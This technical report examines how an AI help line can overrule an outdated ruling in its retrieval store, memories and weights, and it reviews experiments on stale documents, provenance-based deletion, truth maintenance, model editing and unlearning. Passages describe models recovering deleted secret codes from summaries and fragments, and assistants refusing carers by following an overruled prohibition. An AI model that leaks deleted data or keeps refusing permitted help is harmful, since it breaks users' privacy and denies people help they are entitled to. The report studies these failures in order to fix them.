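s(d, q) = 0.5 cos(d, q) + 0.5 r(d) + 0.1 I(d)

where r(d) runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and I(d) is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one thing replacing another. They tried this with Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o on law and medicine, with one current and two outdated documents for each question. When the dates were correct, the new ranking lowered P by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. That is a modest gain, since outdated documents still overturned between 53% and 61% of the correct answers. When the documents had no dates, three of the four results improved by 1 to 4 points and the fourth got slightly worse. When the dates were wrong, the ranking never chose the current document.

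A calculation for the help line shows the appeal and the danger of this formula. Suppose that Ruling 12 dates from February 2026, Ruling 15 from April, Ruling 19 from June and Ruling 31 from October, and that *r* counts months instead of years. In Ruling 31, the son again asks for the maximum dose on his mother's leaflet, so the facts, and therefore the vector, are the same as in Ruling 12.

| Record | Cosine | r | I | Score |
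|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling 31: panel's decision | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Ruling 19: teacher, pupil's inhaler | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Ruling 12: carer, dose on leaflet | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Ruling 15: prescription record | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.46 |

Ruling 31 comes first, and a system that retrieves two records no longer returns Ruling 12. But if somebody asked for the father's prescription record in words whose vector exactly matched Ruling 15's, Ruling 15 would have a cosine of 1 but score only 0.63, behind Ruling 31 at 0.78 and Ruling 19 at 0.68. The system would then leave out the only ruling that keeps the record confidential.

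Scoring by recency lowers the score of every old ruling, good or bad, while a status field can single out the overruled one. The last term of the formula also needs care, since a program that looks for words such as "replaced" might add 0.1 to Record 12's score because of its mark.

### From reading the mark to changing the answer

Ahmed and colleagues also tested what happens when the model does receive a clear mark. They used 50 reversals for which official sources established when the old advice had stopped applying. Each model received the old document and had to choose between the old answer and the new one. It saw every question twice, with only the date of the question changed, so that the old advice was still valid in one version and no longer valid in the other. The measure was

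G = (share of old answers while the advice was valid) − (share of old answers afterwards)

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the change of date scores 0. In one condition, the prompt gave only dates. In the other two, it also included a sentence or a small table showing when the old advice stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
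|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched answers on only 6 and 7 of the 50 items. When the prompt stated when the advice ended, they switched on 47 to 50. So adding the date of the decision to Record 12 would achieve little, but stating when Ruling 12 stopped applying should work almost every time with a large model. The test was easier than a live help line, because the model had one document and two possible answers. It covered only these four models, so there is no direct result for GPT-5.5 or anything newer.

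An experiment on the models' internal activity helps explain the difference. For up to 20 items per large model, Ahmed and colleagues copied the activity at the question's date from the prompt where the advice was valid into the prompt where it was not. This restored almost all of the preference for the old answer. Copying the activity at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. The large models seem to answer correctly by comparing two dates, so the prompt has to contain both the date the advice stops being valid and the current date.

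In a separate test with small models, recognising that a document was out of date was not enough to prevent wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When another prompt told it to follow the outdated documents, it answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly. That prompt did not include the model's own label, so the result does not show that the model would ignore a written mark.

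In an appendix to *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün gave models records with written tags. In the most favourable set-up, a program was given the identity of the relevant record and fetched it where possible. The model's input then included the out-of-date record for 99 questions, and in 82 of these the record was tagged as superseded, retracted or expired. GPT-4.1 mini gave the old fact in 11 of the 82 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 17. In the 17 cases where the record had no tag, GPT-4.1 mini gave the old fact in 6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 10.

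Mullick and Tüzün then added an instruction not to use tagged records. Across all 99 questions, the number of old answers rose from 17 to 18 for GPT-4.1 mini and fell from 27 to 24 for Haiku.

The instruction did so little because most of the old answers came from untagged copies. For 35 of the 89 questions about replaced or cancelled facts, the input contained an entry that repeated the old fact without a tag. These inputs produced all 16 of GPT-4.1 mini's old answers to the 89 questions and 14 of Haiku's 19. When Mullick and Tüzün tagged the copies as well, old answers on the 74 inputs this changed fell from 37 to 8 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 38 to 12 for Haiku. They had to use the answer key to find the copies, and a live system would not have one. Tags seem to work fairly well if they cover every copy, but a mark on Record 12 alone will not stop a later summary from repeating its rule.

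These counts are rough because a program flagged any answer that shared enough words with the old fact. It could flag an answer that mentioned a plan only to say it had been cancelled. Under a stricter threshold, GPT-4.1 mini gave no old answers to the 99 questions. Haiku gave nine without the instruction and three with it. Mullick and Tüzün also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on judging the summaries of a store, not on answering from tagged records.

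A model that gives the new answer may still be partly influenced by the old text. *Lost with a Map* (2026) compared matched conversations in which the same earlier source was current in one and superseded in the other. On the paper's measure of influence, hiding the source from the model had an average effect of 14.7 when the source was current and 6.3 when it was superseded. Some effect remained in every model tested. In a close case, that remaining influence could be enough to bring back the refusal.

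### What a good annotation contains

The annotation should begin with the record's status in plain words. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) happened to include three articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Three models processed the full text of each, and they identified the article as retracted in eight of the nine cases. The sample is small, but putting the status first takes no extra work.

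The date on which the ruling stopped applying comes next, because it is what changed the large models' answers in the 50-item test. The program that builds the prompt should add today's date. In *Knowing the Store*, adding a line with the user's name and the current date raised the number of correct answers on 65 questions with a valid record in view, from 37 to 48 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 38 to 59 for Haiku, partly because the models declined to answer less often.

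"Stopped applying" can still be ambiguous. As *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points out, formal models of legislation distinguish the times when a rule is in force, when it has effect and when it applies. A carer may ask a question the day before the panel's decision and get her reply the day after. The annotation should specify whether the date of the question or the date of the reply counts.

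The mark should also state the new rule, because the search may return Record 12 without Ruling 31. For the same reason, the two records should point to each other. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared database of AI test results, proposes that when a record is corrected, the old version stays and points to its replacement, and the replacement points back. In *Symposium* (2026), a publishing system for AI agents that do science, nobody can alter an old record, so only the new one has a pointer, and it must explain how it replaces the old one.

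The reason for the overruling belongs in the annotation as well, since a reader needs it to tell how far the change extends. For the help line, the most important limit is Ruling 15. The annotation on Record 12 could read:

The review panel overruled Ruling 12, and its record is marked "OVERRULED. Do not follow Ruling 12." Ruling 31 replaces it for every reply sent on or after 12 October 2026, even if the carer asked earlier. Under Ruling 31, when a carer asks for the maximum dose printed on the patient's medicine leaflet, the model gives the printed dose, because the leaflet comes in every box, anybody may read it, and a carer who cannot get the figure may guess. Ruling 15, which keeps the patient's private prescription record confidential, is still in force. Ruling 19 relies on Ruling 12 and is under review.

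Only the status and the end date have direct experimental support. The case for the other lines is based on the failures described above, and nobody seems to have tested an annotation that combines them.

The standing instruction to the assistant also has to change, because "Follow the rulings below" can lead the model to follow Record 12 along with the rest. Changing it to "Follow the rulings below, except any marked OVERRULED" removes the conflict between the instruction and the mark.

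Record 12 is still safest in the archive, with the annotation as a backup in case the search reaches the record by mistake or somebody copies it elsewhere. If the help line wants Record 12 to stay searchable, it can give the assistant only the annotation, because the facts of an old case can shift an answer by themselves, as Yao and colleagues found.

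## Later rulings and summaries built on the old record

Marking or deleting Record 12 changes only one entry in the case base. The assistant can still refuse the teacher under Ruling 19 and the carer under the one-line summary, "discuss medicines only with the patient". Both texts are dependants of Ruling 12, meaning that a person or program derived them from it. A search for the number 12 finds Ruling 19 but not the summary.

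A model that maintains its own store quickly produces entries derived from earlier records. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) ran five long conversations through a program that had a small model write summaries and facts after each session. The model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Ameur and colleagues had planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in the conversations, and the model copied 14 of them word for word into its memories. A larger model, working on ten conversations, copied 60 of 71 secrets. If the help line lets a model condense its rulings, much of the case base may soon consist of text that no reviewer wrote.

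Ameur and colleagues found that when Mem0 deletes a memory, it copies the old text into a history table. Keeping a copy of an overruled ruling does little harm as long as the search never reads the table, which then works much like the archive for Record 12. The copy matters more if the record contains a carer's personal details and the help line has promised to remove them.

### Deleting a message but not its summary

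In AfterDeleteBench, their test with deleted secret codes, Saleh and colleagues built two versions of an assistant's memory for each of 200 invented users. In one, the user revealed a code, a program summarised the conversation, and the program then deleted the user's message. In the other, a neutral message replaced the one containing the code, and everything else stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B then received what was left in the memory and one question asking for the code.

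The model gave the exact code for 68% of the users who had revealed one, and for 64% in a second set with unfamiliar names and wording. It never gave the code in the versions where the user had not revealed it, so the codes it gave came from the deleted message, not from guessing.

These rates depend heavily on how the program made its summaries. It joined the original messages together, so the summary still contained the full text of the deleted message. When the memory had no summaries, the model recovered nothing.

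A further experiment is more informative because no complete copy of any code survived. Each code consisted of a region, a word and a number. Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Across three small models and two sets of 104 users, they recovered between 62% and 99% of the codes with a single question. When the researchers left out the number, no model produced a complete code, but the models still revealed the other two parts for most users.

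Saleh and colleagues then used provenance, the stored information about which records a later text came from. A program removed every summary that listed the deleted message as a source, and rebuilt the summary from the remaining messages if there were any. After that, the models recovered no codes in any setting the researchers tested.

That result is an upper bound on what such a clean-up can achieve, because the benchmark's program created every summary and listed its sources at the same time, leaving no link missing. At the help line, a reviewer might read Ruling 12 and write a staff guideline without citing it, and a manager might paste the one-line summary into a training manual, and the same program would miss both the guideline and the manual.

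A surviving copy can also produce new ones. Saleh and colleagues examined 76 cases from one set in which Qwen had recovered the code. The code came up again in a new session in 64 of them if the system saved nothing, and in all 76 if it saved the answer. The effect was less consistent for the other two models. The help line would run the same risk if it stored its conversations as examples. If the assistant refused a carer because of the summary, that conversation would become a new example of refusing carers, dated after the panel's decision.

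A finding of no recovery can also result from a scoring error. With one answer format, the scoring program recorded no recoveries for Mistral or Phi-3, although 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's 104 contained the code.

### From secret codes to rulings

A system would not guess a code by chance, so every correct answer is evidence of a leak. If the system refuses to give the carer the dose after Record 12 is deleted, that is much weaker evidence that the old ruling still affects it, because it might have refused anyway. The refusal is stronger evidence if a matched system that never had the ruling would have given the dose.

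Rulings are probably harder to remove than codes in this respect, because a single general sentence can bring back a ruling, while a code is useless with a part missing. The one-line summary is enough to decide the carer's case, even though it doesn't mention leaflets or doses.

In another respect the help line's task is easier than protecting a secret, where any text that reveals the secret is a failure. A text that reports Ruling 12 as history does no harm, so the help line only has to find the dependants that could still be used to decide a case.

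### Traces that a search misses

Later rulings and summaries are hard to find when they share few words with the original. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, wrote 456 secrets into fifteen long invented conversations. One or more messages stated each secret, and about eight others implied it only when read together. One secret was that a company had hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. One message mentioned the contract, another mentioned the firm's owner, and others mentioned her marriage and her husband's job.

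Researchers deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with everything derived from them. A model given the surviving evidence could still identify between 85% and 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. The researchers then searched for related messages and had a language model choose ten of the twenty results to delete as well. After those deletions, between 39% and 76% of the secrets remained recoverable.

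What survived depended on how the messages implied the secret. The figures below are for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a store that kept every message word for word.

| How the messages implied the secret | Recoverable after clean-up |
|---|---|
| A chain linking different people or firms | 73% |
| Several facts about one person or firm | 56% |
| The order of events | 32% |
| Values that had to be combined | 17% |

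The chains survived best even though breaking them took the fewest deletions, 2.7 messages on average. Their messages shared names with the deletion request but little of its wording, so the search often missed them. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from sixty messages instead of twenty reduced recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points, whereas deleting all twenty reduced it by at most 6.5.

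At the help line, one guideline might require staff to treat relatives as third parties, and another might forbid giving third parties any information about medicines. Together they would require staff to refuse the carer this information, but a reviewer who searched for "dose" and "leaflet" might find neither guideline.

The comparison is limited because most of the messages in these chains were independent evidence for the secret, not derived from it. Somebody who wants a secret forgotten still has to break the chain. The panel, however, wants to keep independent rulings such as Ruling 15, even though that ruling also points towards saying less to relatives. The experiment can therefore guide the search for traces, but the panel still has to decide which ones depended on Ruling 12.

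After the clean-up, the word-for-word store's own search missed about four fifths of the secrets that a model could still work out from the surviving messages, so relying on trial questions is risky. A carer who words her request unexpectedly may bring up a guideline that no trial question did.

### A prohibition that outlives its source

In the closest experiment to an overruled ruling, Nakayashiki (2026), *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models a business decision and six short memories inherited from earlier work. One memory was a ban on a targeted discount, on the grounds that it had lost the company customers. A newer record had withdrawn the ban, but nobody had updated the memory. A rival then cut its prices, which made the discount attractive. Before deciding, each model could look up the sources of two of the six memories, and a lookup also returned any newer record.

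The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up the source of the prohibition in only about one run in five. In the main experiment, they followed the outdated prohibition in 116 of 150 runs. But when Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show them the right source, they followed the current record in 145 of 150 runs.

The prohibition discouraged checking. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the memory and left the rest, the models looked up that source in about 67% of runs. They may have treated a firm rule as settled, though the experiment does not establish why. "Discuss medicines only with the patient" is worded just as firmly and includes no link for the assistant to follow.

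In a related set-up with three prohibitions, Nakayashiki added a one-sentence instruction telling the models to prefer checking memories that set a limit on one of their options. Decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. Adding the date of the newest source record to each memory did not help. The scenarios were small and scripted, and the outdated rule always blocked the tempting option, so the instruction may work less well in a store full of valid prohibitions. The help line can avoid the problem if, when the panel overrules a ruling, it checks the later rulings and summaries that rely on it before any carer calls.

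### Recording what each ruling rests on

Such a check is easiest if every text lists what it relies on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* with agents that check software and other products before publishing them. A library might be approved because a signing key was valid. A later notice would revoke the key without mentioning the library, so the stored approval would still look valid.

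With an ordinary memory of facts, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unfit to publish because something they relied on had failed. Letting it read the entire store reduced this only to 25%. The rate fell to 0.3% when each verdict was stored with a record of exactly what it relied on, and a program withdrew every verdict whose support had failed.

The program missed some links when the conversation described what an item depended on in a different session from the item's check, and the rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Reviewers should therefore list the rulings they rely on when they decide a case, because a later reader may not be able to reconstruct the list.

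Wang and colleagues relabelled a withdrawn verdict as unsettled rather than false, which prompted the agent to check again. The same label suits Ruling 19, because overruling Ruling 12 removes the reviewers' reason for refusing the teacher but does not show that she should get an answer.

A stricter approach treats everything the writer had in view as a source, whether or not the writer used it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, defines the dependants of a message as every message that a model wrote with it in view, every message written with one of those in view, and so on. In one of her examples, a model sees only the last five messages, yet a fact from the first reaches the eighth because the fourth repeated it. She also shows Microsoft's Copilot removing a fact from its saved memories and then using it again because it was still in the chat history.

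The strict rule identifies dependants that would be missed by guessing at the sources. Ameur and colleagues compared it with listing only the three texts closest in content to each new memory as its sources. After they erased everything linked to the 35 secrets, the topics of three secrets were still readable with the shorter lists, compared with none under the strict rule.

It also removes a great deal that is sound. If a memory draws on *f* turns of conversation, directly or through earlier summaries, and the system forgets a random share *p* of all turns, the chance of losing the memory is roughly

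1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

With *p* = 1%, a memory based on 4 turns has about a 4% chance of disappearing, and one based on 100 turns has about a 63% chance. The measured losses were close to the formula's predictions. With the larger model, forgetting 1% of turns erased 3.8% of the memories when the model had written them from four turns at a time, and 73% when it had written them from whole sessions plus earlier summaries. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving turns restored the quality of the model's answers but required more calls to the model.

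The help line faces the same trade-off. If the software shows reviewers ten old rulings while they draft a new one, the strict rule counts the new ruling as dependent on all ten. If reviewers list only the rulings they relied on, the list is shorter but may leave something out. *MemShift* (2026) similarly treats a record of what a program read as only approximating what its output depends on. For rulings, the reviewers' own list seems the better basis for withdrawing a text, and the list of everything they were shown can guide what else to inspect.

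### Truth maintenance

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces the idea to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Doyle published the next year. Doyle described a separate module, a truth maintenance system, that kept track of beliefs for a problem-solving program.

In its simplest form, the module stores each belief with one or more reasons, and each reason is a list of other beliefs. A belief is "in" if every belief on at least one of its lists is in, and "out" otherwise. Some beliefs are premises, which are in until somebody withdraws them. The module then follows the lists and relabels as "out" any belief that has lost its support.

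The difference between one list and several decides which dependants survive. Suppose that in August a neighbour asked what dose the doctor had written on the father's latest prescription. In Ruling 22, the reviewers refused for two separate reasons: the neighbour was not the patient, as in Ruling 12, and the prescription record was confidential, as in Ruling 15. Overruling Ruling 12 then has these effects:

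| Text | Reasons on record | Status after the overruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling 12: carer, dose on leaflet | Premise: the reviewers' decision | Out |
| Ruling 15: prescription record | The record is private | In |
| Ruling 19: teacher, pupil's inhaler | Ruling 12 | Out |
| Ruling 22: neighbour, dose on prescription | Ruling 12; separately, Ruling 15 | In |
| Summary: "only with the patient" | Rulings 12, 15 and 19 together | Out |

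Ruling 22 survives because Ruling 15 alone is enough to support it. If the reviewers had written that the two reasons justified the refusal only together, both would be on one list and Ruling 22 would be removed. The strict rule Ohrimenko describes would remove Ruling 22 either way. So the record has to specify which reasons are sufficient alone, and a bare list of citations does not do that.

Support also has to lead back to a premise, so a truth maintenance system does not count circular support. Suppose a reviewer bases a new ruling on the summary, and somebody later adds that ruling to the summary's sources. Each would then support the other, and both could remain after Ruling 12 is overruled, even if nothing else supported them.

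Ruling 15 resembles Ruling 12 but does not depend on it, so its status never changes. A program that follows recorded links leaves Ruling 15 alone, while one that withdraws texts by similarity may remove it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, applied truth maintenance to the memories of language-model agents and included this kind of look-alike in their tests. They also kept the original text of every withdrawn memory to answer questions about the past.

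Their experiment gives only weak evidence that following the links improves answers. When they switched that step off, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had also supplied the links by hand, and supplying them is the hard part in practice.

A rival view holds that a belief may stay as long as it fits with the others, wherever it came from. On that view, Ruling 19 would stand until somebody found a conflict with Ruling 31. This would require fewer changes, and it would avoid discarding a ruling only because the reason given for it was wrong, since the ruling itself can still be right. But the assistant would go on refusing teachers for a reason the panel has rejected, and nobody would have to look at the case again. Marking Ruling 19 as unsettled and sending the next teacher's request to a reviewer avoids reversing the ruling automatically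 or continuing to apply it without review.

### Withdrawing and rebuilding the dependants

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, turned this idea into a repair procedure for agents' memories. For the help line, it would run as follows:

1. Follow the links from Record 12 to every text that depends on it, directly or through another text.
2. Withdraw all those texts from the search before repairing any of them.
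3. Decide each ruling again or rebuild each summary, starting with texts that do not depend on another withdrawn text.
4. Check each result, put the sound ones back into service and keep the rest out.

Ruling 22 can be restored without its citation of Ruling 12 once a reviewer confirms that Ruling 15 supports it. Ruling 19 needs a new decision. If the teacher wanted the dose printed on the inhaler's leaflet, the panel's reason applies to her too. If she wanted to know how often the pupil had collected a prescription, Ruling 15 supports refusing her request.

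The summary comes last because it depends on Ruling 19. A new version might read "give carers the dose printed on the leaflet, and keep the prescription record confidential". Somebody should check it against the rulings, because a model could easily shorten it to "help carers with medicines" and undo Ruling 15. *MemShift* notes that software build tools can safely discard old output because rebuilding it always gives the same result. A model that rewrites a summary may produce a different one each time.

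Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure on two sets of agent tasks. When the links were complete, it left no outdated text available, which follows from its design. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected texts available.

Zhao and colleagues restored far more dependants when they supplied a corrected source than when they only deleted the old one. After deletion alone, 22.4% of the dependants they considered repairable returned to service on one set of tasks and 5.1% on the other. With a corrected source, the figures were 45.1% and 33.1%. This is another reason to overrule Ruling 12 with Ruling 31 instead of just deleting it, since the new ruling gives reviewers something to rebuild from. Even so, more than half of the repairable dependants stayed out of service, so the panel should expect to settle many dependants by hand.

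The procedure is very sensitive to missing links. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected texts stayed in service. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did. A single missing link probably hides everything further down the chain.

Texts with no recorded links, such as the original one-line summary, need a separate search. *TRACE* (2026) has a model propose a broad set of possible dependants and then check each one against the original records. A change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination, but a later conversation about trains does not invalidate a travel plan just because they share a topic. The help line could use the same check to test whether the assistant could follow each stored text together with Ruling 31. It could do so with Ruling 15, but not with the summary.

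Few existing systems are likely to do any of this automatically. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or discarding it.

Cleaning the case base also does not undo any training on Ruling 12. Zhao and colleagues tested one agent that held outdated information both in stored texts and in an adapter. When they applied unlearning only to the adapter, 83.4% of the agent's later actions still relied on outdated information, because the old texts remained available. When they repaired only the stored texts, that share fell to zero, but the adapter suppressed the old information in 12.5% of tests, up from 8.7% before any repair. Doing both kept the share at zero and raised suppression to 86.4%.

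## Changing a ruling held in the weights

Suppose the help line's developer trained Ruling 12 into the weights in March 2026 by fine-tuning the model on several hundred requests from relatives, each paired with a refusal. By October, when the panel issues Ruling 31, the developer has fine-tuned the model twice more. One of those rounds included the teacher's refusal under Ruling 19.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it aims at |
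|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the old examples | The training data, a list of the examples that came from Ruling 12, and a copy of the model from before March | A model that never learned the ruling |
| Fine-tuning on the new ruling | The current weights and a varied list of cases with the new answer | The new answer |
| Model editing | The current weights and a sentence to change | A new ending for that sentence, with everything else as it was |
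| Unlearning | The current weights, the old examples and a sample of behaviour to keep | Removal of the old answer |

A developer who fine-tunes or edits the model is trying to overrule Ruling 12. Unlearning and retraining without the old examples are ways to erase it, and the developer then has to supply the new answer separately.

### Retraining without the old examples

The developer lists the training examples that came from Ruling 12, deletes them and repeats the training. Repeating all of a language model's training is usually too expensive, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues note in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). But Ruling 12 entered the weights only in March, so the developer can load the copy of the weights saved just before then and repeat the three rounds of fine-tuning that followed.

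The deleted examples do not affect the new model, because no step of its training used them. But the model can still learn the old rule from any example the developer left off the deletion list, such as the teacher's refusal.

The older the ruling, the more training the developer has to repeat. To overrule Ruling 12, the developer has to replace the old examples with examples of Ruling 31 and repeat seven months of fine-tuning. A developer who wanted to remove a five-year-old ruling would probably have no usable copy of the model to start from.

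### Fine-tuning on the new ruling

Corrective fine-tuning starts from the current weights. The developer writes requests from carers in many wordings, about many medicines, and pairs each with a reply that gives the printed dose. Each example should include the text of the leaflet, because doses differ between medicines and the model might otherwise memorise figures instead of learning to read them out. Other examples repeat the refusals that must stand, such as the one for the father's prescription record.

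For each example, the loss is −log π_θ(y | x), where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the wanted answer y after request x. Lowering the loss makes that answer more likely.

This loss makes no use of the old refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains on pairs of answers to the same request:

L_DPO = −(1/β) × average of log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

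- x is the carer's request.
- y_w is the preferred answer, the printed dose, and y_l is the rejected one, the refusal.
- π_ref is the model as it was before this training.
- σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number, and a larger β makes the training ease off sooner as the new model moves away from the old.

Each pair contains the withdrawn answer and its replacement, the two parts of an overruling. But the loss depends only on the gap between their likelihoods, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. The developer should therefore check that the model has become likely to give the replacement dose.

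Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of parameters that either kind of training has to adjust. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 65,536.

### Model editing

Editing changes a model's weights with a calculation for a single sentence instead of training on many examples. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They scrambled the model's internal representation of the name "Space Needle", then restored the original internal values one at a time to see which brought the right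 answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer values at the last piece of each subject's name mattered a great deal.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated a weight matrix W in one of those layers as a lookup table. W maps a key vector k, which represents the subject, to a value vector Wk, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. ROME changes one entry of the table in three steps.

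1. Find the key k\* by placing short random texts before the subject and averaging the vectors that reach W.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "[subject] is a".
3. Replace W with a matrix Ŵ that turns k\* into v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The edit has to correct the error v\* − Wk\*, and Λ is that error after scaling. C is a matrix computed from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. It measures which directions are common among other keys, and its inverse C⁻¹ steers the change away from them. The sign ᵀ turns a column into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name.

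For any other key k, the value changes by Λ × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, so the edit affects another request in proportion to its key's overlap with k\*. For example, suppose each key has two numbers and C is the identity matrix, so that the overlap is the dot product of the two keys. The first number of each value favours refusing and the second favours disclosing, and W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0). The edit must change the carer's value from (4, 0) to (0, 4).

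| Request | Key | Overlap with k\* | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer, in the wording of the edit | (2, 1) | 5 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Carer, in other words | (0, 2) | 2 | (4, 0) | (2.4, 1.6) |
| Father's prescription record | (1, 2) | 4 | (5, 0) | (1.8, 3.2) |

The edit works for the wording it was made with, but the carer who phrases the request differently still gets a refusal, and the assistant now discloses the record that Ruling 15 protects. The numbers are invented, and C⁻¹ is there to limit side effects like that disclosure, but nothing in the formula ensures that two wordings of the same request have similar keys.

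A ruling is also awkward to edit. Each leaflet has its own dose, so no single answer could replace the refusal. The developer would have to edit a judgement, so that the model completes "giving a carer the printed dose is" with "permitted" instead of "forbidden". That edit might not change how the assistant behaves.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a set of examples to forget, and aims to make the current model behave like one that somebody had retrained without them. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse by minimising

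L_GA = average of log π_θ(y | x) over the examples to forget

Here y is the old refusal, so each training step makes it less likely. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the refusal's probability long after it has become improbable.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on question-and-answer profiles of 200 invented authors, then used gradient ascent to remove two of them. The model came closest to a retrained one at the sixth step, then quickly got worse. With longer runs, its answers turned into gibberish.

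Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred answer:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log( 1 + [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^β )

This loss can't fall below zero. Each step has the same direction as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

w = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start the two models are identical and w is 1. With β = 1, when the refusal's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, w is 2 × 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.18, so the pressure fades as the refusal disappears. When Zhang and colleagues removed 20 of the 200 authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the other 180 gave answers close to a retrained model's while largely preserving the original model's other abilities. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes this combination as common practice.

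For the help line, the drawback is that the formula contains only the refusal, so the model's next most likely answer takes its place. That answer could be the same refusal in other words, or it could be false. After NPO, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors with fluent but false sentences, and a carer who got an invented dose would be in more danger than one who got none. Some unlearning methods train the model to reply "I don't know" instead, which for the carer is another refusal.

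A developer who knows the right answer has little reason to leave it out of training, and including it turns negative preference optimization (NPO) into direct preference optimization (DPO). Unlearning is better suited to removing information, such as the personal details of a carer whose case went into the training data. Even if the model then gives those details a low probability, its weights may still contain them.

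### How well edited judgements survive rewording

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) is the closest test of editing a ruling. Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to write short moral judgements in four ethical frameworks: care ethics, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. For each framework, they wrote 30 broad actions and expanded them into 300 specific ones. Each entry pairs an action with a usual judgement and an unusual one, and the edit should replace the first with the second. For example, cheating on an exam usually illustrates "dishonesty", and the edit should change this to "creativity".

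Ripa and Davies made the edits in GPT2-XL, the model Meng and colleagues had studied. They checked whether the new judgement appeared after the exact wording, after ten rewordings of the action and after ten rewordings of the verb. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are averages over the specific actions in all four frameworks.

| Method | Exact wording | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
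| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC: stored edits beside the model | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE: examples in the model's input | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME scored low on reworded actions in every framework, between 0.23 and 0.30. Ripa and Davies took the key from the action phrase, and a reworded action no longer contains that phrase. Carers vary their requests in this way. One asks for "the maximum dose on the leaflet" and another asks how many tablets Dad can have in a day.

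Edits still carried over poorly to reworded actions when many were made at once. Ripa and Davies used MEMIT, a method related to ROME, to edit all 300 specific actions of a framework together. The edits scored 0.93 on the exact wording and 0.26 on reworded actions.

SERAC and IKE don't change the model's own weights, and both do much better than ROME on reworded actions. IKE puts examples of the edit in the model's input, much as a case base does. On this evidence, low-rank fine-tuning or text in the input is a better choice than ROME for a developer who wants a correction to hold when an action is reworded.

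The evidence has several weaknesses. GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and has only 1.5 billion weights, and ROME did better in a larger model. On rewordings of the broad actions, it scored 0.47 in Llama-2-7B and 0.30 in GPT2-XL. In care ethics and virtue ethics, GPT2-XL barely preferred the usual judgement to the unusual one before the edit, so there was little to overrule. In each test, the model only had to finish a sentence with a word or two, and a model that completes "cheating illustrates" with "creativity" may still advise a student not to cheat.

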